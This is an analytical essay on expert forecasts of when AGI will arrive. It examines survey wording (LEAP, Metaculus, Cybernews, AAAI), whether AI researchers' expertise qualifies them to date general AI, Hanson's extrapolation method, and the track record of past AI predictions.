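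The same approach caused confusion in the first wave, in the summer of 2025. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. But in the first release of the report, Murphy and colleagues described the 23% as the chance the average expert gave of the world most closely mirroring the rapid scenario, not as the share of panelists expected to choose it.

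Critics soon objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election. Likewise, two panelists who expect 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario should both write 30%, even if one is barely confident in that estimate and the other is almost certain of it.

The answers also depend on how reliable people think the panel is. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that 85% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

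0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

Treating her answer as a probability would overstate her belief by half. Her best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. If the institute penalises the squared error, as LEAP does, she should give the average, 35%. If it penalised the absolute error, she should give 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes.

Few people work this out during a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others probably misread it too.

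The institute accepted the criticism, and by early December 2025 it had changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It defended the question, partly because nobody can score a plain probability of "rapid progress" if people still disagree in 2030 about what happened. It also argued that a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened could still usefully predict what the others would say, and it pointed out that its main findings rest on several questions. These are fair reasons for asking about the vote, but they don't justify reporting a vote share as a probability. The correction also can't establish what respondents thought they were answering. One critic suggested asking respondents for both their own probabilities and their forecast of the panel's verdict, which would have avoided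 the problem.

People also interpreted the slow scenario differently, despite reading the same text. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought this was close to AGI and complained that panelists had no slower option to choose. The institute replied that "best matching" also covered slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy and colleagues summarise the scenario as progress levelling off near current capabilities. Specifying how often the software has to work, and in how many homes the robots have to succeed, would probably remove some of this disagreement. The rest would be about what AI could already do in 2025, rather than about forecasts.

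The 2026 question about AGI improves on the earlier one because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree, rather than the size of the vote. But in its heading for the results, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote only that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. It left out both the vote and the condition attached to 2050.

### One community, two tests

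Metaculus lets the public forecast two versions of AGI, each with a written test. Both require a single unified software system, not a bundle of specialised programs. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has an easier test than Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
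| Knowledge and reasoning | Sentences with ambiguous pronouns; school-leavers' mathematics at the 75th percentile | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam set, and 90% on average |
| Other skills | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Programming problems at job-interview level; assembling a detailed model car |
| Median, summer 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
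| Middle half of the forecast, summer 2025 | December 2025 to May 2030 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| Median, late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The July 2026 dates come from Metaculus's list of its AGI questions. A member of the community could easily believe both dates, since the general system has to pass a harder conversation test and work with physical objects. The order of the dates makes sense, unlike the gap between HLMI and FAOL in the AI Impacts surveys.

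In the summer of 2025, the community's median forecasts for the two tests were about five years apart. For the harder test alone, the middle half of the forecast spanned fourteen years. That range combines each person's own uncertainty with disagreement between people, so it doesn't measure disagreement alone. But people were evidently far more uncertain about the date for that one test than the gap between the two medians would account for.

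Different groups of forecasters can also give different dates for the same test. The Manifold prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses Metaculus's criteria for general AI and shows an expected date of 2036. Part of the difference from Metaculus's date probably comes from the method, because an expected date is an average, and a few very late possibilities make it later. The market is also small.

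Over the year to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI slipped by almost sixteen months, while the date for general AI slipped by three. The difference is more likely due to the rules for the easier test than to forecasters becoming so much more pessimistic about that test alone. The system must be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and AI companies have little reason to spend time on an Atari game from the 1980s. A model might be able to pass for years before anyone tries it on the whole list of tasks. Precise resolution criteria, the written tests that decide whether an event has happened, prevent arguments over the word "AGI", but forecasters must also predict whether anyone will carry out the test.

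### Who thinks AGI is already here?

The Cybernews poll, which ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026, gave its 103 respondents a definition of AGI. According to Playtech, the definition described a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

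Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the first of these figures as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI means and how mature it is. That is plausible even though the poll supplied a definition, because "a wide range" could mean dozens of tasks or nearly all of them. And since developers train language models on text about almost everything, it's hard to say which activities differ from those a model was trained for. Ana and Ben could have agreed about every current model and still ticked different boxes in this poll. Cybernews would have had to ask about particular abilities to find out how many respondents were in that position.

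The poll is too small to carry much weight. The 22.3% is 23 of 103 people, and even for a random sample of that size, the usual margin of error would be about eight percentage points, giving a range from 14% to 30%. Respondents could be anyone who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, in fields from alignment to autonomous systems. About 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America, which may not match where AI researchers work.

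Another answer makes the results harder to interpret. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% said that AGI exists or will exist within five years. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% must have said both. They may expect the breakthrough very soon, or they may have had a more demanding idea of AGI in mind when answering the question about breakthroughs.

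A researcher could tick "already exists" in this poll and still give LEAP a date of 2050, because the poll's definition is much easier to meet. It requires AI to match a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks, while LEAP's requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly everything they do in every office job.

### What the experts still disagree about

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement over timelines. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Metaculus's two tests support the view that definitions matter, and the wide split in LEAP's answers about mathematics and drugs supports the view that other disagreement remains. But Sarma and colleagues cite no study that holds both definitions and information constant, so we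 don't know how much of the disagreement definitions explain. Researchers could measure this by asking the same experts for dates under several definitions of AGI, then comparing the variation between definitions with the variation between experts.

Sarma and colleagues identify three factual disputes behind the disagreement that remains. The most important one for timelines is whether current methods are enough. Optimists point out that language models have improved predictably as developers increased data and computing power over several orders of magnitude, and they see no reason why this should stop. Sceptics doubt that this improvement will lead to general intelligence even if it continues. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. There is also a narrower dispute about training data. According to one estimate,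 developers will use up the stock of good, public, human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032, and it isn't clear how well AI-generated text can replace it.

Survey results on this point again depend on wording. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* covers a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. More than three-quarters of respondents did not believe that scaling up current methods *alone* would lead to AGI. In the Cybernews poll, just over half thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary. Someone who expects ordinary improvements to current methods to be enough would belong to the first group but not the second, so the difference does not necessarily mean that researchers became more optimistic between the surveys.

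Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle problems unlike anything in their training. Scores on familiar tests won't do much to resolve the disagreement, because both sides expect them to keep rising. The review cites evidence from 2024 that models fail on unfamiliar problems, but models have changed a lot since then.

People also disagree about how fast AI will spread through the economy. In one field experiment, consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Research in Denmark found very little effect on the labour market up to early 2024. People who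 expect AI to spread slowly take such results as evidence of real obstacles. Others reply that electricity also took decades to raise productivity, and that more capable systems could help firms adopt them.

This dispute should have only a small effect on LEAP's date for AGI, because LEAP's definition requires the system to be on sale but doesn't require any business to have reorganised around it. The dispute matters much more for forecasts of AI's effect on society, which LEAP asked for in the same wave. It used a scale on which electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". The Forecasting Research Institute found that 53% of the experts who had also answered in 2025 thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level for AI by 2040, while nearly half thought another level was more likely.

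The last dispute is about how much AI will speed up AI research. Suppose two researchers agree on a definition of AGI and agree that reaching it would take 20 years at today's pace. If the first expects that pace to continue, she will predict 2046. If the second expects AI to make research four times as fast from now on, he will predict 2031. Sarma and colleagues mainly discuss what happens after AI reaches human level at key tasks, when some expect a leap within months and others expect a decade or more of bottlenecks. The speedup changes the date of AGI only if it begins before that point.

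In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% said that AI can already improve itself, meaning that it can help build a better version that can continue the process with less human involvement. "Less human involvement" could describe anything from a model that writes code under supervision to one that runs a laboratory. Even if measurements showed AI doing a larger share of research, that would not settle whether it can already improve itself, because companies might need the extra help just to keep progress at its present rate. The most useful evidence would be AI companies' internal records of productivity and of whether people or AI wrote their code, but the companies keep most of these records private.

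## Does knowledge of narrow systems tell a researcher when general AI will arrive?

Most people who answer surveys about AGI work on something more specific. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI means human-level AI) lists the areas in which respondents to its 2016 survey had worked longest, including speech recognition, robotics, graphical models and network analysis. A speech researcher knows a great deal about why a program mishears people on a bad phone line, but it is much less clear that this helps her predict when machines will be able to do every job.

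Here is the doubt as an argument:

1. Building a system for one task mainly teaches a researcher what that task needs.
2. Dating general AI takes other knowledge: how well methods carry over to new tasks, how fast investment and computing power will grow, and which problems remain unsolved.
3. So a researcher can be very good at building narrow systems without being good at dating general AI.

Researchers' dates for general AI could still be accurate, but we would need a reason to think so other than their skill at building narrow systems.

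### What people learn from building a narrow system

The first premise fits the chess programs of the 1990s well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with techniques that were of little use outside chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), points out that some people had expected that building a chess champion would require progress towards AGI. When Deep Blue won, they mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought.

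He expects this to keep happening, because the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. A researcher whose system succeeds therefore has trouble telling whether the method is powerful or the task was easy.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016. He took it as evidence that existing methods would go further than he had expected, because it applied fairly general learning techniques to Go. Someone who builds a narrow system learns about both the task and the method, and knowledge of the method can carry over to other tasks.

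The first premise has weakened since then. A researcher who adapts a language model to read contracts is working on one task, but she sees firsthand where a much more general system fails. She probably didn't train the model, though, and may know little about how the next one will differ.

The second premise is better supported. Even people who understood the methods well did not foresee how broadly they would apply. In AAAI (2025), a report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a panel of senior researchers says that five years earlier most of their colleagues would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour by describing, in ordinary English, what kind of response it should choose. Developers now use this method.

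Growth in investment and computing power depends on chip factories, electricity supply and investors' patience, which few AI researchers study. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, so respondents had to guess about other people's resources. Most academics have never had a budget close to that of such a laboratory.

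When general AI arrives also depends on whether AI will speed up research. In the same survey, 299 people judged an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely. Judging the argument partly requires understanding the economics of research, so knowing how to train a neural network isn't enough.

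Researchers are much better placed to know which problems remain unsolved than to know when general AI will arrive. How much this knowledge helps them predict a date depends on whether they can also judge how long those problems will take to solve.

### Conditions for reliable judgement

Psychologists have found that experts' reliability depends heavily on the kind of task they face. *Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau's review of studies of many professions, found that astronomers, livestock judges and chess masters did well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists did badly. The successful groups mostly judged fairly stable things, faced similar problems repeatedly, could break a problem into parts, and found out whether they had been right. The others more often had to predict human behaviour, in varied cases and with little feedback.

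Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although they came from opposing traditions. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied how experienced fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that people can be expert in one part of their job and not in another, as when an auditor is excellent at checking accounts but may be much worse at spotting fraud.

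AI researchers could have the same kind of divided expertise. Good predictions of next year's score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, require very different conditions from good predictions of when AGI will arrive, although the two tasks look similar.

| Condition | Next year's benchmark score | The date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns | Scores have tended to rise with data and computing power | No earlier arrival of AGI to learn from |
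| Prompt feedback | A number within a year | Perhaps decades later, and open to dispute |
| Repeated practice | Many tests and models | One event |
| Clear target | The same test for everyone | Several competing definitions |
| Separable parts | Different types of question | Nobody has a complete list of the parts |

Benchmarks are also an imperfect way to practice forecasting. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data. A forecaster may get only one or two attempts at predicting results on a benchmark before it stops being useful. Researchers who never wrote down a forecast also learn little from the results, since it's easy to see a new score and feel they had expected it.

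Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against. Forecasts of smaller milestones can fill some of the gap, but their accuracy is a separate question, and they don't give anyone practice at predicting AGI itself.

Being good at short-range forecasts helps less than one might expect in predicting when general AI will arrive. Suppose a system is 100 points short of some target, and one researcher expects it to gain 5 points a year while another expects 7. After a year their forecasts differ by only 2 points, which might be within the noise of the test, but one expects the system to reach the target in 20 years and the other in about 14. This example assumes that both researchers know how far the system is from the target, and nobody knows that for AGI.

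Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so they don't rule out good forecasts of rare events. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they have a well-tested theory of how the planets move. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress, and survey respondents who give a date in a few minutes probably rely heavily on intuition.

### The case for discounting researchers' dates

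Yudkowsky argues in his essay that no event short of AGI will make everyone agree that AGI is near. Much of his argument is about why researchers can't foresee its arrival. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

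A few anecdotes don't show how often experts make this mistake, and Yudkowsky accepts that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. He argues that researchers usually make this forecast because they can't see how to solve the problem, which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two.

Most researchers are also worse placed to predict a breakthrough than Wright and Fermi were. A breakthrough arrives when the people who know the most can produce it, but a typical researcher has only average knowledge. Physicists outside Fermi's project could still have thought nuclear energy was decades away while his team was building the reactor in a Chicago squash court. The median survey answer has the same problem, because it reflects what the middle of the profession believes.

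One reader of the essay replied that an ordinary researcher still learns something from seeing no sign of AGI in published work. That seems right, although the evidence gets weaker as companies publish less about their methods. But anyone can now test the products companies release, so outsiders are not as ignorant as most physicists were in 1942.

Yudkowsky's argument about difficulty is harder to answer. In 2017 he asked people how long it had taken for the hardest things neural-network researchers could do to become a week's work for one graduate student, and the most common answer was five years. Leading researchers don't stay on problems that a student can now solve in a week. They move on to the next hard problem, so their work always feels difficult, however fast the field is moving. If they judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels, it will never seem to get closer.

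He also suspected that many predicted dates don't come from any model of progress. At a conference where prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Two people answered, tentatively. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that no system would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Scores were then between 50 and 60%, and a few months later a new system reached 70%.

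This doesn't show that the panel knew nothing, since Yudkowsky credits most of them with realising, once he had asked, that they needed very wide margins. Long-range forecasts can also be more reliable than short-range ones. We can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day six months from now. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive could be similar if progress mainly follows smooth trends, such as growth in computing power. But if progress depends on a few discoveries, a researcher who can't say what will happen in two years has little basis for a confident claim about what will happen in twenty.

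A date that keeps moving back isn't proof of bad forecasting either. Another reader of the essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. You should always expect to need another 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depended on a discovery with the same chance of arriving every year, experts could correctly say "twenty years away" for decades. They should also say that it might come next year, a possibility that a survey's headline date leaves out.

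These arguments count against any confident date, including an early one from someone without access to the leading projects. They support giving a wide range of dates.

Karnofsky similarly argued in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no field of experts was devoted to AI timelines. A forecaster has to compare AI models with animal brains, estimate the cost of training future systems, work out what very fast economic growth would look like, and check how earlier predictions turned out. That takes knowledge of neuroscience, economics and history as well as AI, and no job or credential covers all of these.

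Karnofsky compared relying only on AI researchers for timelines to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Such companies know some of what is relevant, but forecasting is different from building. He also thought that researchers seemed not to have thought very hard about the question.

The field's history gives some support to this. According to AAAI, AI researchers became wary of speculating about the future after over-promising had led to several "winters", periods when interest in the field collapsed. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the speculating. If so, researchers have had little practice at long-range forecasting, partly because their profession discouraged it.

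Karnofsky's own estimate for transformative AI, about 50% by 2060, was close to what he took researchers to believe, so he wasn't trying to dismiss an answer he disliked. Since 2021, LEAP has begun asking a large panel for forecasts every few months and scoring them. Sarma and colleagues still consider forecasting methods immature and recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

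### What researchers can add

The climate comparison is weak because we can ignore the oil companies and still ask climate scientists, who have studied the question for decades, but we have far fewer other sources to consult if we ignore AI researchers.

Economists understand growth and investment but rely on others to learn what AI can do. Professional forecasters may be better at expressing uncertainty, but they get many of their facts from researchers. People who run AI companies are closest to the leading projects but have a stake in the answer. Fortune (2025) observes that predictions of early AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. None of these groups clearly has all the relevant knowledge, so widening the range of dates is more reasonable than replacing researchers' dates with another group's.

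Researchers also know about obstacles that a graph of computing power would not show. AAAI describes making AI systems factually accurate as the largest topic in AI research today, and says that most scientists are pessimistic about solving it soon. An economist who looked only at investment could miss this, so researchers can improve a forecast by pointing out such omissions.

Wright knew the obstacles to flight better than almost anyone, but knowing about an obstacle doesn't tell anyone how long it will last. According to the AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI, which covers systems that act in the physical world, the field may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for an agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. That leaves a large uncertainty about timing, because the date depends heavily on whether the field has some of those building blocks or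 most of them.

Researchers' views are more relevant than they were in 2016 because general methods have spread. Specialists in vision, speech and robotics now often use similar neural networks, and many adapt models that someone else trained for general use. Their knowledge of how these models learn and fail is directly relevant to forecasting technical progress. It is much less relevant to forecasting investment, but the single date reported in the surveys depends on both.

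### Asking about the past instead

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, tried to base a forecast on the progress researchers had seen in their own areas. At a conference in 2012, he asked people with twenty years in the field how far their area had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he put the figure at 5 to 10% for his own area, probability methods, and the people he asked roughly agreed. He inferred that human-level AI was at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries.

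This is the same calculation that gave a median of 19 years for the 2023 AI Impacts answers. If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *n* years, the remaining time at the same pace is

n/f − n.

Melanie Mitchell told Hanson in 2012 that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human-level performance in twenty years. At that rate, it would take another 380 years (20/0.05 − 20) to get there, arriving in 2392.

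Hanson kept asking people until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects their answers. The last column here shows the results of the same calculation for some of those answers.

| Researcher | Subfield | Asked in | Progress in 20 years | Human level at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
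| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Passed human level earlier | Already reached |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | 2195 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Under 0.5% | After 5997 |

Hanson asked people to judge their field as it was conceived twenty years earlier. This was sensible, because they might otherwise have defined the field by the problems it had since solved. He also asked about something researchers had lived through, which suits the conditions for expertise better than asking them when general AI will arrive.

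But to say that a field has come 5% of the way, a researcher has to know how much work remains as well as how much has been done, and Yudkowsky argued that researchers don't know how much remains. It's hard to believe that anyone could reliably tell 5% from 10%, yet if the true figure in Mitchell's field was 10%, the estimated wait falls from 380 years to 180.

The AI Impacts version asks how far people's areas have come since they started in them, so it doesn't require twenty years of experience. AI Impacts extrapolated 107 of the 2016 answers and got a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The same calculation for Hanson's answers gave 372 years.

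Most of the difference seems to be related to experience. Answers from the 69 people with less than ten years in their area implied a median wait of 24 years, compared with 86 years for the 38 with ten years or more. Only eight people had at least twenty years, and their median was 142 years.

Extrapolating from the progress made during one's own career can give experienced researchers longer timelines even when everyone agrees on the facts, so their longer timelines don't necessarily show that they are wiser or more sceptical. Suppose a field stood at 0 in 1996, 4 in 2011 and 10 in 2016, on a scale where human level is 100. A researcher who started in 1996 has seen it cover 10% of the distance in twenty years, which implies another 180 years. One who started in 2011 has seen it cover 6 of the remaining 96 points, or 6.25%, in five years, which implies another 5/0.0625 − 5 = 75 years. Their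 estimates differ by more than a century only because the second researcher started after progress sped up.

When AI Impacts surveyed researchers, 67% said progress in their area was speeding up. In Hanson's survey, four of the nine people whose views on this he recorded said the same. AI Impacts' summary of Hanson's survey mentions only one of them, although its table lists all four. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate recent progress, so acceleration may not account for the whole gap.

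Acceleration can make a straight-line extrapolation very wrong. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance after twenty years, and the distance covered doubles every five years. The field needs a little over four more doublings to reach 100%, which takes about 22 years, compared with 380 on a straight line.

The straight-line extrapolation also depends on an assumption about computing power. Suppose that the computing power available to AI researchers grew a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson's first survey. Expecting progress to continue at the same rate for 372 years on the grounds that conditions will stay the same means expecting more than 18 further thousandfold increases, a factor of about 10⁵⁶, which no physical computer could provide. If computing power stops growing much sooner, progress might slow and long waits would become more plausible, but those twenty years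 would then be a poor guide to the pace.

AI subfields don't advance separately. In 2016, Kautz's estimate implied that AI would not master language until 2196, although he had noticed faster progress in the previous five years. ChatGPT appeared six years later, and language models can now do much of what his field was attempting in the 1990s. The methods behind them also spread to computer vision and robotics. A specialist in either subfield who extrapolated from its past progress would not have counted on those methods.

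This helps explain why Hanson and his critics disagree. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he thinks AI progress is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. The average pace across subfields is decent evidence of when general AI will arrive if progress consists of many small advances, each useful in a few places, but it is nearly useless if progress depends on a few big advances that help everywhere.

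Even a researcher who knew the right pace for every subfield would still need to know which subfields must reach human level before general AI arrives. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the *median* subfield gets there. HLMI would require waiting for the slowest, which would take almost four thousand years on Hanson's list. In the 2016 answers, people who named machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, while people who named a narrower area implied 44. This is odd, because the whole can hardly reach human level before its parts. The 12-year difference needs some caution, though, because AI Impacts gives the sizes of these groups as 69 and 70, which can't both be right for 107 responses.

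### Will current methods lead to AGI?

Researchers might be better at answering questions about methods than about dates. The AAAI panel's survey included one about methods, and 76% of respondents said that scaling alone was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. People often cite this figure as evidence that AGI is far away.

Reports of the survey describe its question differently. Fortune quotes the wording as "scaling up current approaches". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes it as scaling up large language models, which is narrower. By early 2025 researchers were combining language models with other techniques, including training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. A respondent could count that as a current approach or a new one.

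The sample was also more mixed than the headlines suggest. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the 475 respondents as AI researchers, but AAAI says about a fifth were students. Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, as Live Science treats it, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI. AAAI warns that the embodied AI respondents were self-selected. If as many people chose AGI as chose reasoning, the 76% would be a share of about 260 people, probably those with more interest in the subject or stronger views on it.

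Even a perfect sample would only tell us what people think of one *route* to AGI. Suppose that a respondent gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2045. She also thinks that if scaling fails, there is a 50% chance that some new method will get there by the same year. Her total is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

A researcher who doubts that scaling will produce AGI could answer "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and still think AGI is more likely than not by 2045. Another who expects scaling to work eventually, but thinks a lack of funding will delay it by several decades, would answer "likely" and give a much later date. The AAAI result therefore doesn't contradict the AI Impacts respondents who expect high-level machine intelligence in the 2040s.

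The question about scaling seems closer to researchers' expertise than the question of when general AI will arrive. Researchers know what current methods do badly, and they can answer it without predicting how much companies will spend. Yann LeCun, who shares the respondents' doubts, has worked on neural networks for decades.

But answering the question also requires predicting what will happen when models become much larger, and most respondents have never trained one at the largest scale. AAAI notes that scale and cost currently keep academia from developing the leading models. An academic may understand a model's mathematics very well but have little experience of what changes when a company makes it ten times larger.

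Respondents' backgrounds may also matter. Among those who answered the questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of an AI system with human-level reasoning. They may know about weaknesses of neural networks that enthusiasts overlook, or they may favour the tools they have spent their careers on, and we can't tell which from an answer of "unlikely".

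A researcher who thinks that scaling won't be enough can test that view by naming a specific task she expects a model trained with ten times the computing power to still fail at. She can then find out within a few years whether she was right.

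## How accurate have AI experts' forecasts been so far?

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet because their dates are still in the future. Forecasts of particular achievements, such as writing a good school essay or beating professionals at poker, can often be checked within a few years. Some of the founders of AI research expected human-level machines far too soon, while recent forecasters have more often underestimated progress on particular tests.

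### Early dates for human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

For the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of many early predictions. He thinks that people exaggerate how bold Simon's forecast was, because Simon also expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. This is only a partial defence, because people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were better at all of them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary, for example, still does better to operate and leave the typing to him. Simon's claim about what machines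 would be *capable* of was plainly wrong in 1980.

The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful, giving ranges and revising them, but his ranges still ended too early. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years.

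The most quoted prediction of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained serious errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But he did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

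Ordinary researchers were more cautious than these famous enthusiasts. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 computer scientists taken the year before. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of them expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first group's deadline passed in 1992 without such systems. The second group's passed in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so anyone who counts today's language models as AGI would say that its latest dates were only slightly too early. The group that expected a wait of more than 50 years did best. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so we can't tell whether the 27% were making firm predictions or hesitant guesses. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for such forecasts.

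The median answer in that poll was about fifty years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compared it with ten surveys made since 2005 and found that only two had a longer median. The comparison is rough, because the poll doesn't seem to have offered any option between 20 and 50 years. Still, the respondents don't seem to have been carried away by hype. By contrast, all six of the pre-1980 public statements that AI Impacts collected put human-level AI less than thirty years away.

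AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows the same difference in later decades. People who volunteer a prediction publicly give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys, probably because someone with an exciting view is more likely to publish it. The field's reputation for wild optimism therefore comes largely from people who chose to make predictions, and it is weaker evidence about researchers who answer surveys.

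### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of these forecasts. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year they gave a 50% chance.

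The predicted dates for AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Many predictions nevertheless put AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

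One cynical explanation for the clustering is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away to be proved wrong during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

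The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data had no column identifying experts, only one for predictions justified by "expert authority", with exactly 62 entries. The comparison therefore counted AI researchers who backed a date with a model or an argument as non-experts, and outsiders who relied on experts' opinions as experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

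Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala blamed a misunderstanding between them about how he had coded the data. He noted that Katja Grace could find the error only because they had published the data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the kind of person who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
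|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

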